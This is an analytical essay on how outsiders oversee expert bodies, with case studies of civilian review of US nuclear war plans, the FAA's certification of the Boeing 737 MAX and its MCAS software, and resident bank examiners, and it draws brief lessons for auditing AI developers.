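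The procedure left little chance for closer review. Eisenhower approved a general policy, the Joint Chiefs turned it into guidance, and the staff in Omaha turned the guidance into a plan. Gates and the Chiefs had a few weeks to review the plan. They flew to Omaha for briefings on 1 December 1960 and accepted it about a week later. The planners had meanwhile created a special secrecy category for it, Extremely Sensitive Information. In 2004 Burr still thought it possible that no civilian official had ever seen the SIOP itself.

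### Kistiakowsky in Omaha

George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, was a chemist who had worked on the first atomic bomb and knew much more about explosives than about planning a bomber raid. He went to Omaha in November 1960 with George Rathjens, from his staff, and Herbert Scoville, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA. Burr reports that Power cooperated only because Eisenhower had signed a letter giving Kistiakowsky "about as much authority as that of the secretary of defense".

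The visit may have been the Navy's idea. Rathjens said so in American Archive's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* (1986), but added that he could no longer separate what he knew then from what he had read since. The Navy feared that the Air Force would use the plan to justify buying more bombers. Navy officers had already listed many of the right questions, and several of Kistiakowsky's conclusions matched theirs.

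Eisenhower had asked about method, so Kistiakowsky wanted to know how the staff chose targets, set the damage required and assigned weapons. The planners stressed that their procedure was objective. But in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, Kistiakowsky reported "so many consecutive steps involving judgment" that the scoring of targets and the computer calculations hardly mattered. In two important parts of the work, the staff ran the calculations and then redid the results by judgment. He warned that when officers used the same methods to plan for a smaller force that had survived a surprise attack, they might produce false evidence that the country had too few weapons.

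Rathjens had time left over, so he asked for an atlas, picked the Soviet city that looked most like Hiroshima, and checked which weapons the plan assigned to it. The plan assigned one weapon of about four megatons, roughly 300 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and three more of over a megaton each.

The guidance helps explain such numbers. The Joint Chiefs had asked for a 90% probability of severe damage to some kinds of target. Rathjens recalled that the planners treated 90% as a minimum and aimed at 97% for many targets. That November, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained about a 97% standard for 202 aim points. If each weapon independently has a chance *p* of getting through and destroying its target, the chance that at least one of *n* weapons succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Rathjens put a weapon's chance of arriving at 50 to 70%, so let *p* be 0.6.

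| Weapons assigned | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93.6% |
| 4 | 97.4% |

Three weapons meet a 90% standard and four meet a 97% standard. The fourth costs as much as the first but adds less than four percentage points. On average 2.4 of the four would get through, so the target would probably be hit more than once. A busy minister might not question a difference of a few points in a standard, but it could mean hundreds of extra weapons across the whole plan.

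Accounts differ on how strongly Kistiakowsky's party objected. Kistiakowsky wrote in his memo that the staff was following its directives and that the plan was the best "that could be expected under the circumstances". He formally advised putting it into effect and reviewing the procedures afterward. Rathjens remembered telling the president that there was a lot of overkill and confirming the president's worst fears. The two accounts are compatible, since censors have removed several of the memo's criticisms and other papers that Burr describes show that Kistiakowsky did question the overkill. He also objected that the planners counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation.

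Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Rathjens expected Eisenhower to dismiss Power within a week, and was astonished when nothing happened. With less than two months left in office, Eisenhower sent the report to Gates, who passed it to the Joint Chiefs and the planners for comment on 20 January 1961, the day the administration ended. General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, complained two months later about one statistical comparison and avoided the main criticisms. Nobody with power over the planners acted on the problem Kistiakowsky had found, and the plan took effect on 1 April.

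### McNamara's analysts

McNamara, a former president of Ford with a background in statistics, became defense secretary that January and visited Omaha within two weeks. The senior Navy officer on the planning staff reported that McNamara's questions about probabilities were "penetrating" but that he was "weak in his knowledge of weapons effects". He had interactional expertise in the arithmetic, which was the part of the subject that mattered most.

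Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, told him that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90% to 70% would halve the forces needed, and raising it to 99% would double them. The formula above gives almost exactly those ratios for any value of *p*.

McNamara also asked how many weapons the planners' criteria would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The planners said three of 80 kilotons each, or 240 kilotons in all. York thought the total would be a megaton. The plan assigned more than seven megatons to the city that Rathjens had looked up, nearly thirty times the planners' answer. Military targets near that city may explain part of the difference, but the difference also shows the risk of asking specialists what their rule implies when one could ask for the entry in the plan.

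McNamara also asked to see the raw intelligence. Gerry Miller, a naval officer on the planning staff who later became an admiral, recalled in American Archive's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller, 1986* (1986) that naval officers had long thought SAC's estimates of Soviet strength were inflated. After looking at the evidence, McNamara said that the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles, did not exist.

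To do this sort of work routinely, he hired civilians, several of them from RAND, a research institute that the Air Force had founded. Charles Hitch, an economist, reorganised the defense budget around missions, so that officials could compare a Navy missile with an Air Force bomber meant for the same job. Alain Enthoven, another economist, ran the systems analysis staff, which usually asked how much an extra unit of spending would add. As an example, he and Wayne Smith estimated in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76% of Soviet industry and 800 would destroy 77%. The second 400 would add only one percentage point of industrial destruction, but would kill some 22 million more people.

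Many officers hated being questioned in this way by people who had never commanded anything. White, by then retired, wrote in 1963 that he was alarmed by the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls type" of defense intellectual who had come to Washington. Enthoven is said to have told one general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. The remark was rude but fair, because officers knew from practice how to fly bombers and keep missiles ready, but nobody had practical knowledge of how a nuclear war would go.

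The analysts had more influence on the number of missiles the country bought than on where it aimed them. The revised plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 and allowed a president to hold back some strikes or to attack only military targets. A declassified official history counted as many as "4,000 different courses of action", according to the National Security Archive (2007), a research institute in Washington. Burr quotes an insider who called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". Both descriptions can be true, because a few large strikes can be combined into many options that are all large.

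The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) concludes that this first revision under McNamara remained massively destructive. A Joint Staff review of June 1964, published by the National Security Archive (2018), still included an option to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. McNamara had changed his instructions to the planners but had not enabled anyone to check the resulting plans.

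Civilian analysis did not always favour restraint. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen wrote a critique of the war plan (the SIOP) and an alternative to it. A covering memo, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), describes the alternative as a small, well-coordinated surprise attack on Soviet long-range nuclear forces. This attack would have killed far fewer people than the SIOP, and the lower death toll might have made it more tempting to use.

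### Guidance that did not reach the plan

Later presidents kept asking for smaller options. In 1974 the Joint Chiefs offered Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, a "limited" response in case the Soviet Union invaded Iran. The United States would have fired 200 nuclear weapons at the southern Soviet Union. Kissinger reportedly screamed at them, according to *‘The Bomb’ offers a chilling reminder of the dangerous futility*, a Christian Science Monitor review of a book by Kaplan. Jimmy Carter in 1980 and Ronald Reagan early in his presidency signed directives calling for limited strikes and ways to spare cities.

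Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, reports that the planners followed these directives loosely at best. The options meant to spare cities would still have destroyed them, probably in part because many military targets were in or near cities, as Kistiakowsky had noticed in 1960. Every strike option was also large. Nobody had the job of comparing the finished plan with the president's instructions.

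Historians made the same mistake as the presidents, because the directives they could read described what presidents had requested, not what the war plan contained. In 2004 Burr wrote that the structure of the attack options had changed fundamentally in the late 1970s, after Nixon and Carter pressed for limited options. Miller later published his recollections in a memoir by General Lee Butler, the last commander of SAC, and Burr's 2020 account puts the change in the mid-1980s or later.

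### Miller's review

In the early 1980s, Franklin Miller, director of strategic policy in the defense secretary's office, began to notice that the war plan did not match presidential guidance. It took him several years to reach a position where he could act on it. According to NucleCast's *The Honorable Frank Miller*, he was directly in charge of nuclear deterrence and targeting policy from 1985 to 2001, outlasting several defense secretaries and SAC commanders.

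Miller gained access in stages, first assembling a small group of analysts in the defense secretary's office. By the autumn of 1986, Burr reports, the group had obtained targeting data previously closed to civilians and had found that the plan contained no limited options and no real way to spare cities. With the support of the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, the group then wrote guidance for limited options and for sparing cities. It also found that the plan could send US pilots in Europe to attack targets that other commands were already going to strike, and corrected this. This account rests largely on Miller's recollections, and the documents needed to check it remain classified.

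Once the team had the data, it could examine the targets one by one. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb* describes a case in which three Soviet targets lay within range of a single weapon, but planners had given separate instructions for each. Anyone who compared the three entries could see the duplication without knowing how to fly a bomber, but the division of labour in Omaha had discouraged such comparisons.

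A broader review began under Dick Cheney, who became defense secretary in 1989 and, according to military sources, was willing to spend time understanding the issues. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* (1991) reported that a small team of senior Pentagon civilians had spent two years on the review and proposed removing 1,000 to 2,000 or more of about 8,500 targets. By January 1992 the number of targets had fallen by more than a third since 1989, according to the paper's *U.S. Reviews Its Strategic Nuclear Deterrence Plans* (1992).

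The end of the Cold War explains less than a third of the cut in targets. About 10% of the targets were dropped because Soviet forces left Eastern Europe and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance there, collapsed. Officials made the rest of the cut by reinterpreting presidential guidance more realistically and counting effects of nuclear explosions beyond blast, such as fallout. Thirty years earlier, Kistiakowsky and several admirals had asked for these wider effects to be counted.

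Eisenhower had feared that the war plan would generate demand for weapons, and critics later argued that planners found targets for whatever weapons they had. *Strategic Weapons*, a 1991 report by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, called the relationship between targeting and the size of the arsenal "indirect". The *Los Angeles Times* judged that the cuts had largely confirmed the critics' view.

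Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. A former senior military officer told the newspaper in 1991 that military leaders, not civilians, had asked for the review, because US nuclear forces had "taken on a life of their own". An Arms Control Association review of Kaplan's book credits Miller and his civilian colleagues. Butler had pushed for reform from the Joint Staff before he took over SAC, so the officer was probably right that some of the pressure came from inside the military. But Cheney and the military reformers would have had much less evidence without what Miller's group had collected since the mid-1980s.

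### Why Miller's team got further

Miller's civilians had more time to work on the war plan than Kistiakowsky or McNamara did, though they were not better planners than the officers in Omaha and probably knew less about weapons than Kistiakowsky. Kistiakowsky heard three days of briefings and reported to a president who was about to leave office. McNamara stayed for seven years, but he also had to rebuild a budget and manage a war in Vietnam. Miller worked on the subject year after year, so officers could not expect to outlast him, and he could check whether the next version of the plan had changed.

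His team also worked from the targeting data, which made it harder for the planners to choose what civilians learned. A few analysts were enough because the questions they needed to ask were fairly simple, such as whether an option spared the city, or how many weapons would fall on a factory and why. They could ask again when an answer was poor, as in Cohen's "unequal dialogue", without a president having to conduct the conversation himself.

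These reviews needed backing from the president or the defense secretary. A letter from Eisenhower got Kistiakowsky access to the planners in Omaha, but he had no similar backing to make them change what he found. Miller had that backing from two defense secretaries, Weinberger and later Cheney. The government also owned the data and employed everyone who held it, so a determined defense secretary could order its release without going to court.

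### The planners' objections

The planners' first defence was secrecy. Wide knowledge of the targets would have helped the Soviet Union, and unnamed sources did leak the 1991 review's totals to the *Los Angeles Times* before Cheney had approved them. But totals are not a target list, and a small team with clearances adds little to the risk. SAC also relaxed the rules when it suited. Rathjens recalled in his American Archive interview that, on another visit, Power cleared a whole committee to see secret satellite photographs because he hoped this would help him win support for a new bomber. Power had no authority to do so and later received a reprimand.

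They also argued that outsiders who removed parts of the plan would damage the whole. When General David Shoup, the head of the Marines, asked whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not fighting, Power reportedly replied that it "would really screw up the plan". The argument had some merit, because the plan sent early strikes against air defences to open corridors for later bombers, and a civilian who removed the wrong targets could have got aircrews killed. That risk is a reason to redesign a plan with the planners' help, roughly as Miller's group did when it wrote new guidance and left the detailed work to the planners in Omaha.

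In GBH's *Interview with Gerry Miller, 1986* (1986), Admiral Miller insisted that even the early plans had options beyond massive strikes. But Rathjens remembered that the president could say yes or no and little else. Shoup wrote in February 1961 that existing procedures for withholding strikes were not effective enough, which suggests that options existed on paper but senior officers doubted they would work.

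The complaint that the civilians were amateurs is best supported in McNamara's case, because he did misjudge weapons effects. But the professionals had left fire and radiation out of their own damage estimates, and other professionals, in the Navy and the Army, were the first to object. In 1991 the Joint Chiefs endorsed the civilians' cuts. Butler, who by then commanded SAC, promised to examine every proposed target himself and called the exercise "my sanity check". Officers would probably not have taken the civilians' work further if they thought it had wrecked the plan.

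That endorsement shows that the cuts made sense to people who understood the work, but not that the smaller plan deterred the Soviet Union as well as the larger one would have. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, within months of the review, and the United States never had to carry out either version.

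## Aircraft certification: the FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines test the judgments of aircraft certifiers every day by flying the planes they approve, but nobody could test a nuclear war plan this way. In the United States the certifier is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the Department of Transportation. It employs engineers and test pilots, so it has far more expertise than a parliamentary committee. No US airline can fly a new model without its approval, and it can ground a whole fleet with one order. The FAA nevertheless approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

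### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A manufacturer with a new airliner applies for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. The manufacturer and the FAA settle which regulations apply and what evidence will count. The manufacturer then runs tests and analyses, and for each requirement someone must make a finding of compliance, a formal judgment that the evidence meets the rule. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

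If a manufacturer changes an older design, the FAA can amend the existing certificate. It then examines the changed parts and whatever they affect, and can skip the rest. Boeing used this route for the MAX, the latest version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the main technical inquiry into the MAX, found a gap in this procedure. The MAX kept the previous 737's angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. Because none of the changes affected these sensors, nobody had to reassess them, even though new software relied on them. The review team, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, wanted certifiers to also examine existing parts that affect how a changed system works.

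US law lets the FAA delegate findings to qualified private persons. Boeing holds an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which some of its employees, called authorised representatives, make findings on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. At the time of the joint review, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, of whom 24 were engineers, and it assigned two technical staff to each of five Boeing models. World of Aviation, reporting on a 2021 audit, gives the office's staff count as 47.

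If each of those 1,500 people produced one hour of work a week that needed checking, each FAA engineer would have 62.5 hours' worth to check every week. The FAA could also call on specialists in other offices, and delegation is meant to spare it from checking everything. But the overseers then have to choose what to check, and to choose well they need to know which parts of a design are new and dangerous. The FAA at first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. It later delegated others that it had meant to keep, along with safety documents on the software that caused the crashes.

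### MCAS, from first description to the crashes

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilot. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed.

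In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the test in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. At least four authorised representatives knew of the test. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

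Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to act. It took the figure from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The joint review could find no studies to support the figure, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, so the FAA's own guidance contributed to Boeing's error.

Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative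 concurred. According to the minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

Flight tests then showed that the MAX handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in the four seconds that Boeing allowed for a pilot to respond. A full movement took just over nine seconds, so a pilot who needed ten seconds would respond only after it had finished, when MCAS could activate again.

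Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud.

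Boeing left its safety assessment unchanged because its engineers still considered high speed the critical case. In December 2015 an authorised representative had asked whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016 a representative again raised the danger of false sensor readings, but colleagues discounted the concern and it went no further.

According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard that Boeing had given MCAS wider powers, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the changes. The joint review found that the information Boeing did submit about MCAS was scattered across several documents. A summary of the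 hazard analysis arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design.

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX with a newly fitted, faulty sensor took off from Denpasar in Indonesia, and MCAS began to push its nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew which switches cut power to the stabiliser. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta without him. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

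Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that referred pilots to existing procedures. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. Officials judged that the warning to pilots was enough until new software was ready, and the MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. HSToday reports that the inspector general later found that the FAA's steps after the accidents broadly followed its own risk process, which suggests that the process may be more at fault than the officials.

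### Skill, information and overruled specialists

The Department of Transportation's inspector general completed a fuller audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, in February 2021. The three inquiries agree on most of the facts but stress different causes.

| Inquiry | Missing skill | Missing information | Pressure from managers |
|---|---|---|---|
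| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Too few experienced FAA engineers, and very few experts on how pilots interact with machines | MCAS described in fragments; safety analysis late and out of date | Signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised representatives |
| House committee | FAA staff asked too few questions | Boeing withheld crucial facts; FAA offices did not share what they knew | FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour |
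| DOT OIG | Guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in old models | FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash | Undue pressure within Boeing's ODA |

The best explanation for the FAA's approval of MCAS is that its specialists lacked information about the system. The joint review believed that they would probably have demanded a formal paper on MCAS if they had known the details. Such a paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the surfaces pilots use to raise the nose.

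The House committee makes a serious charge that FAA managers overruled specialists, but its example concerns lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. The FAA's certification engineers did not know enough about MCAS to raise an objection that a manager could overrule. The committee also cites a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff. In it, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them. Engineers who expect to be overruled may stop asking questions, which could have affected the MAX's certification too, though nobody has shown that it did.

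Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". But investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, which had a Republican chairman, were also harsh. They concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency decided whether the MAX could fly again, and they thought senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general.

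Regulators' skill would have mattered more if the FAA had seen the full analysis. According to the joint review, the safety target for false MCAS activation was a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing met this target by multiplying the probability of a malfunction by one in a thousand, its figure for how often the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range. A malfunction probability of one in 10,000 would therefore pass. The review team thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation, a problem that a reader would have to know the guidance well to notice.

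Spotting another mistake required less specialised knowledge. Boeing had analysed a worst case in which one sensor stops working while the other gives false readings. It had rated that case catastrophic, so it saw no reason to repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. But that case requires two failures, and MCAS took its readings from one sensor. If, for illustration, each sensor failed independently on one flight in 100,000, both would fail on the same flight once in ten billion flights, while the sensor feeding MCAS would fail 100,000 times as often. One of Boeing's own authorised representatives did ask what happens when only one sensor fails, and someone without an engineering degree could have asked the same question.

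The FAA would not have learned enough about MCAS by questioning only Boeing's leaders. The MAX's chief project engineer told House investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. The people who did know were lower in the company, and Boeing's procedures made it hard for them to talk to the FAA. A representative with a question had to try to settle it inside the company first, and write a summary of any conversation with the FAA.

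The inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, and both organizations had defended the MAX as compliant with the regulations. The House committee saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the rules were at fault. Some of the rules were old. Advisers had recommended changes to a central safety regulation in 2001, but the FAA had still not adopted them when it certified the MAX. Manufacturers were therefore free to use what the joint review called "geriatric guidance".

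### The case for delegation

Few people who have studied aircraft certification want to abolish delegation. Most aviation authorities use it, and the system that includes it has a very good safety record. In the five years before the joint review, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years. Manufacturers employ many of the people who understand a new design best. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself.

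FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that a special committee on certification delivered its report in January 2020. The committee, appointed by the transportation secretary, judged the certification system effective and supported delegation. The joint review did not object to delegation in principle, and held that extensive delegation need not reduce safety if the FAA stays closely enough involved.

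Elwell's figures are for a proposal that few critics had made. The FAA could have kept the review of the MCAS safety documents in-house, as it first intended, without hiring thousands of people. A few more experienced engineers and a rule about which findings to retain would have helped considerably. The safety record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it predates Boeing's ODA, which began in 2009. Before then, the FAA itself appointed individual Boeing engineers as its representatives, and they dealt directly with FAA staff.

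The conflict of interest is harder to address. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In August 2017 Boeing found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagree did not work on most of the MAX fleet. An authorised representative agreed that Boeing could leave the fault uncorrected until 2020. Boeing told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. As of September 2020, the House committee knew of no action the FAA had taken against Boeing.

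Frontier AI developers also test most of their own models, and the staff who test them usually have no duty to any regulator. Boeing's representatives had such a duty in writing but still generally kept bad news inside the company. Licensed private AI auditors would face similar pressure if developers chose and paid them.

### The 2020 act and the expert panel

The FAA was much more cautious about letting the MAX fly again than it had been about certifying it. It set up an independent board of safety and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS software (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The new version compares both sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot overpower the pilot. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 after a 20-month review. It also took back from Boeing the job of issuing each MAX's airworthiness certificate.

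In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed all three kinds of failure. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA has to approve each authorised representative, and the representatives may speak to its staff directly. Managers who interfere with the representatives risk penalties. The FAA also has to check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on a new or unusual safety-critical feature. The act also authorised money for more specialists.

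Congress later relaxed one of the act's requirements. The act gave manufacturers two years, after which the FAA could approve only airliners with a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Every current Boeing airliner except the 737 had one. When Boeing could not get two further versions of the MAX certified in time, Congress exempted them in December 2022, on the condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

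In 2021, the inspector general doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious risk inside Boeing's ODA and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the audit's conclusion that "much work remains".

The act also required a panel of outside experts to examine the safety culture of companies with delegated powers. The FAA did not appoint the panel until January 2023. The panel's report on Boeing, published in February 2024, found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the staff on safety. Boeing had reorganised its ODA to make it harder to retaliate against authorised representatives, but the panel thought managers could still do so. It made 53 recommendations.

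### The door plug

By then there had been another Boeing accident. On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines MAX was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out. Nobody died, but eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug the previous September so that others could repair damaged rivets. They closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and nobody made the required record of the job.

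The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, announced its findings in June 2025. It blamed Boeing for not giving its factory workers enough training, guidance and supervision to follow the procedure for removing parts. It also faulted the FAA, whose inspections and audits had not made Boeing correct repeated breaches of that procedure.

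The accident is an imperfect test of the 2020 act, because most of the act concerns the approval of designs and this design was sound when the bolts were installed. The missing bolts were a case of hidden action, unlike MCAS, which was largely a case of hidden information because people at Boeing knew things that the FAA did not. A duty to disclose could not have helped because there was no record of the job. The FAA could have found the problem only by watching the work or by noticing how often such records were missing. Mike Whitaker, who then led the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off, relying too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspection.

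The FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories, a step towards the resident examiners that bank supervisors use, and limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. A production limit hurts a manufacturer far more than the FAA's usual fines. In September 2025 the agency proposed penalties of $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024. By comparison, Boeing would have owed Southwest at least about $200 million over simulator training. A $3.1 million fine will not deter a company from pursuing a gain of that size, even if it is certain to be caught. The crashes cost Boeing many billions of dollars, but the risk of such losses had not deterred its managers either, presumably because they did not expect the aircraft to crash.

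One of the alleged violations suggests that the act had not ended the pressure on authorised representatives. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee pressed a representative to sign off a MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. But the representative had judged correctly, and the FAA found out about the pressure.

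The FAA has since returned some of Boeing's powers. It renewed the company's ODA for three years from June 2025 and raised the production limit to 42 a month that October. From 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. If the aircraft Boeing certifies have more faults than those the FAA certifies, the FAA will have its own evidence for taking the power back.

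## Bank supervision: examiners who work inside the bank

US bank supervisors have worked inside the largest banks for decades. Resident examiners are government officials based permanently at the bank they supervise, where they meet its managers and read many of the same reports. Some proposals for overseeing AI developers copy this arrangement, and Anthropic has compared its use of outside evaluators with it. Research suggests that supervision makes banks safer, but examiners with good access do not always press banks to fix the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, 31 of its supervisors' demands for correction were still open.

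### What examiners can see and demand

Bank supervisors enforce rules, but they also deal with conduct that no rule forbids. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes the supervisor's job as finding and correcting conditions that could threaten a bank's health now or later. William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told a Senate hearing in 2014 that a supervisor was more like a fire warden than a police officer on the beat. For example, banks must hold a minimum amount of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and an accountant can check whether they do. But a bank can satisfy every capital rule while relying on a poor model of its own risks, and a supervisor may tell it to fix the model.

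The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has a Board in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, which employ most of its examiners. A dedicated team monitors each bank with assets of $100 billion or more. Some teams have desks in the bank, while others work from the Reserve Bank and visit. According to the Federal Reserve, the teams meet regularly with managers, sometimes weekly, and study internal risk reports. They also conduct horizontal examinations, reviewing the same subject at several banks and comparing the results. A bank has few legal grounds to refuse examiners access to its documents or staff. Since 2006, it has been able to give them legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. The FAA had no comparable view of Boeing's daily work on MCAS.

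Examiners give each bank a confidential rating, known as CAMELS after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay depositors who want their money back) and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component from 1 (best) to 5, and use judgment rather than an average to set an overall score on the same scale. Holding companies, which own the banks, receive separate ratings.

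If examiners find a weakness, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank has to propose a plan and a timetable, and the examiners track its progress. If the bank moves too slowly, they can impose a formal order, fines, or limits on growth, dividends and mergers. The Fed publishes formal orders but keeps the earlier demands secret.

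Secrecy makes managers more candid and avoids frightening depositors, who might rush to withdraw their money if they learned that their bank had a poor rating. But it also prevents shareholders, journalists and most legislators from telling whether a supervisor is doing its job until a bank fails.

### Training, commissions and rotation

A new examiner usually starts as an assistant, often straight from university. She spends three to five years taking courses and working on examinations under experienced colleagues. After passing the agency's tests, she receives a commission, which qualifies her to lead examinations. Teams at large banks also include specialists in subjects such as risk models and computer security.

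An examiner's commission certifies skill in examining banks, and few examiners have run one. An examiner can tell whether a loan file supports the grade the bank gave the loan, even if she has never made a loan. This is close to interactional expertise, and she gains it much as Collins and Evans recommend, through years of conversation with practitioners. AI does not yet have an equivalent profession of examiners.

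Agencies generally move the head of a large-bank team to another bank after about five years so that she does not grow too close to the managers. A 2004 law also makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving the agency before they can work for a bank they supervised. These precautions do not always work. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained confidential supervisory papers from a former colleague still at the Fed. Goldman dismissed him and paid New York State $50 million.

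Rotation also has a drawback, because an examiner who moves takes with her what she has learned about the bank and whose answers to trust. The same kind of loss happened on a larger scale in 1983, when an office move led nearly all of a supervisor's experienced staff to leave at once.

### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised thrifts in five states. Thrifts, also called savings and loan associations, took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the office moved to Dallas at short notice, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than go. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they split almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, no more than three thrifts per supervisor was considered normal.

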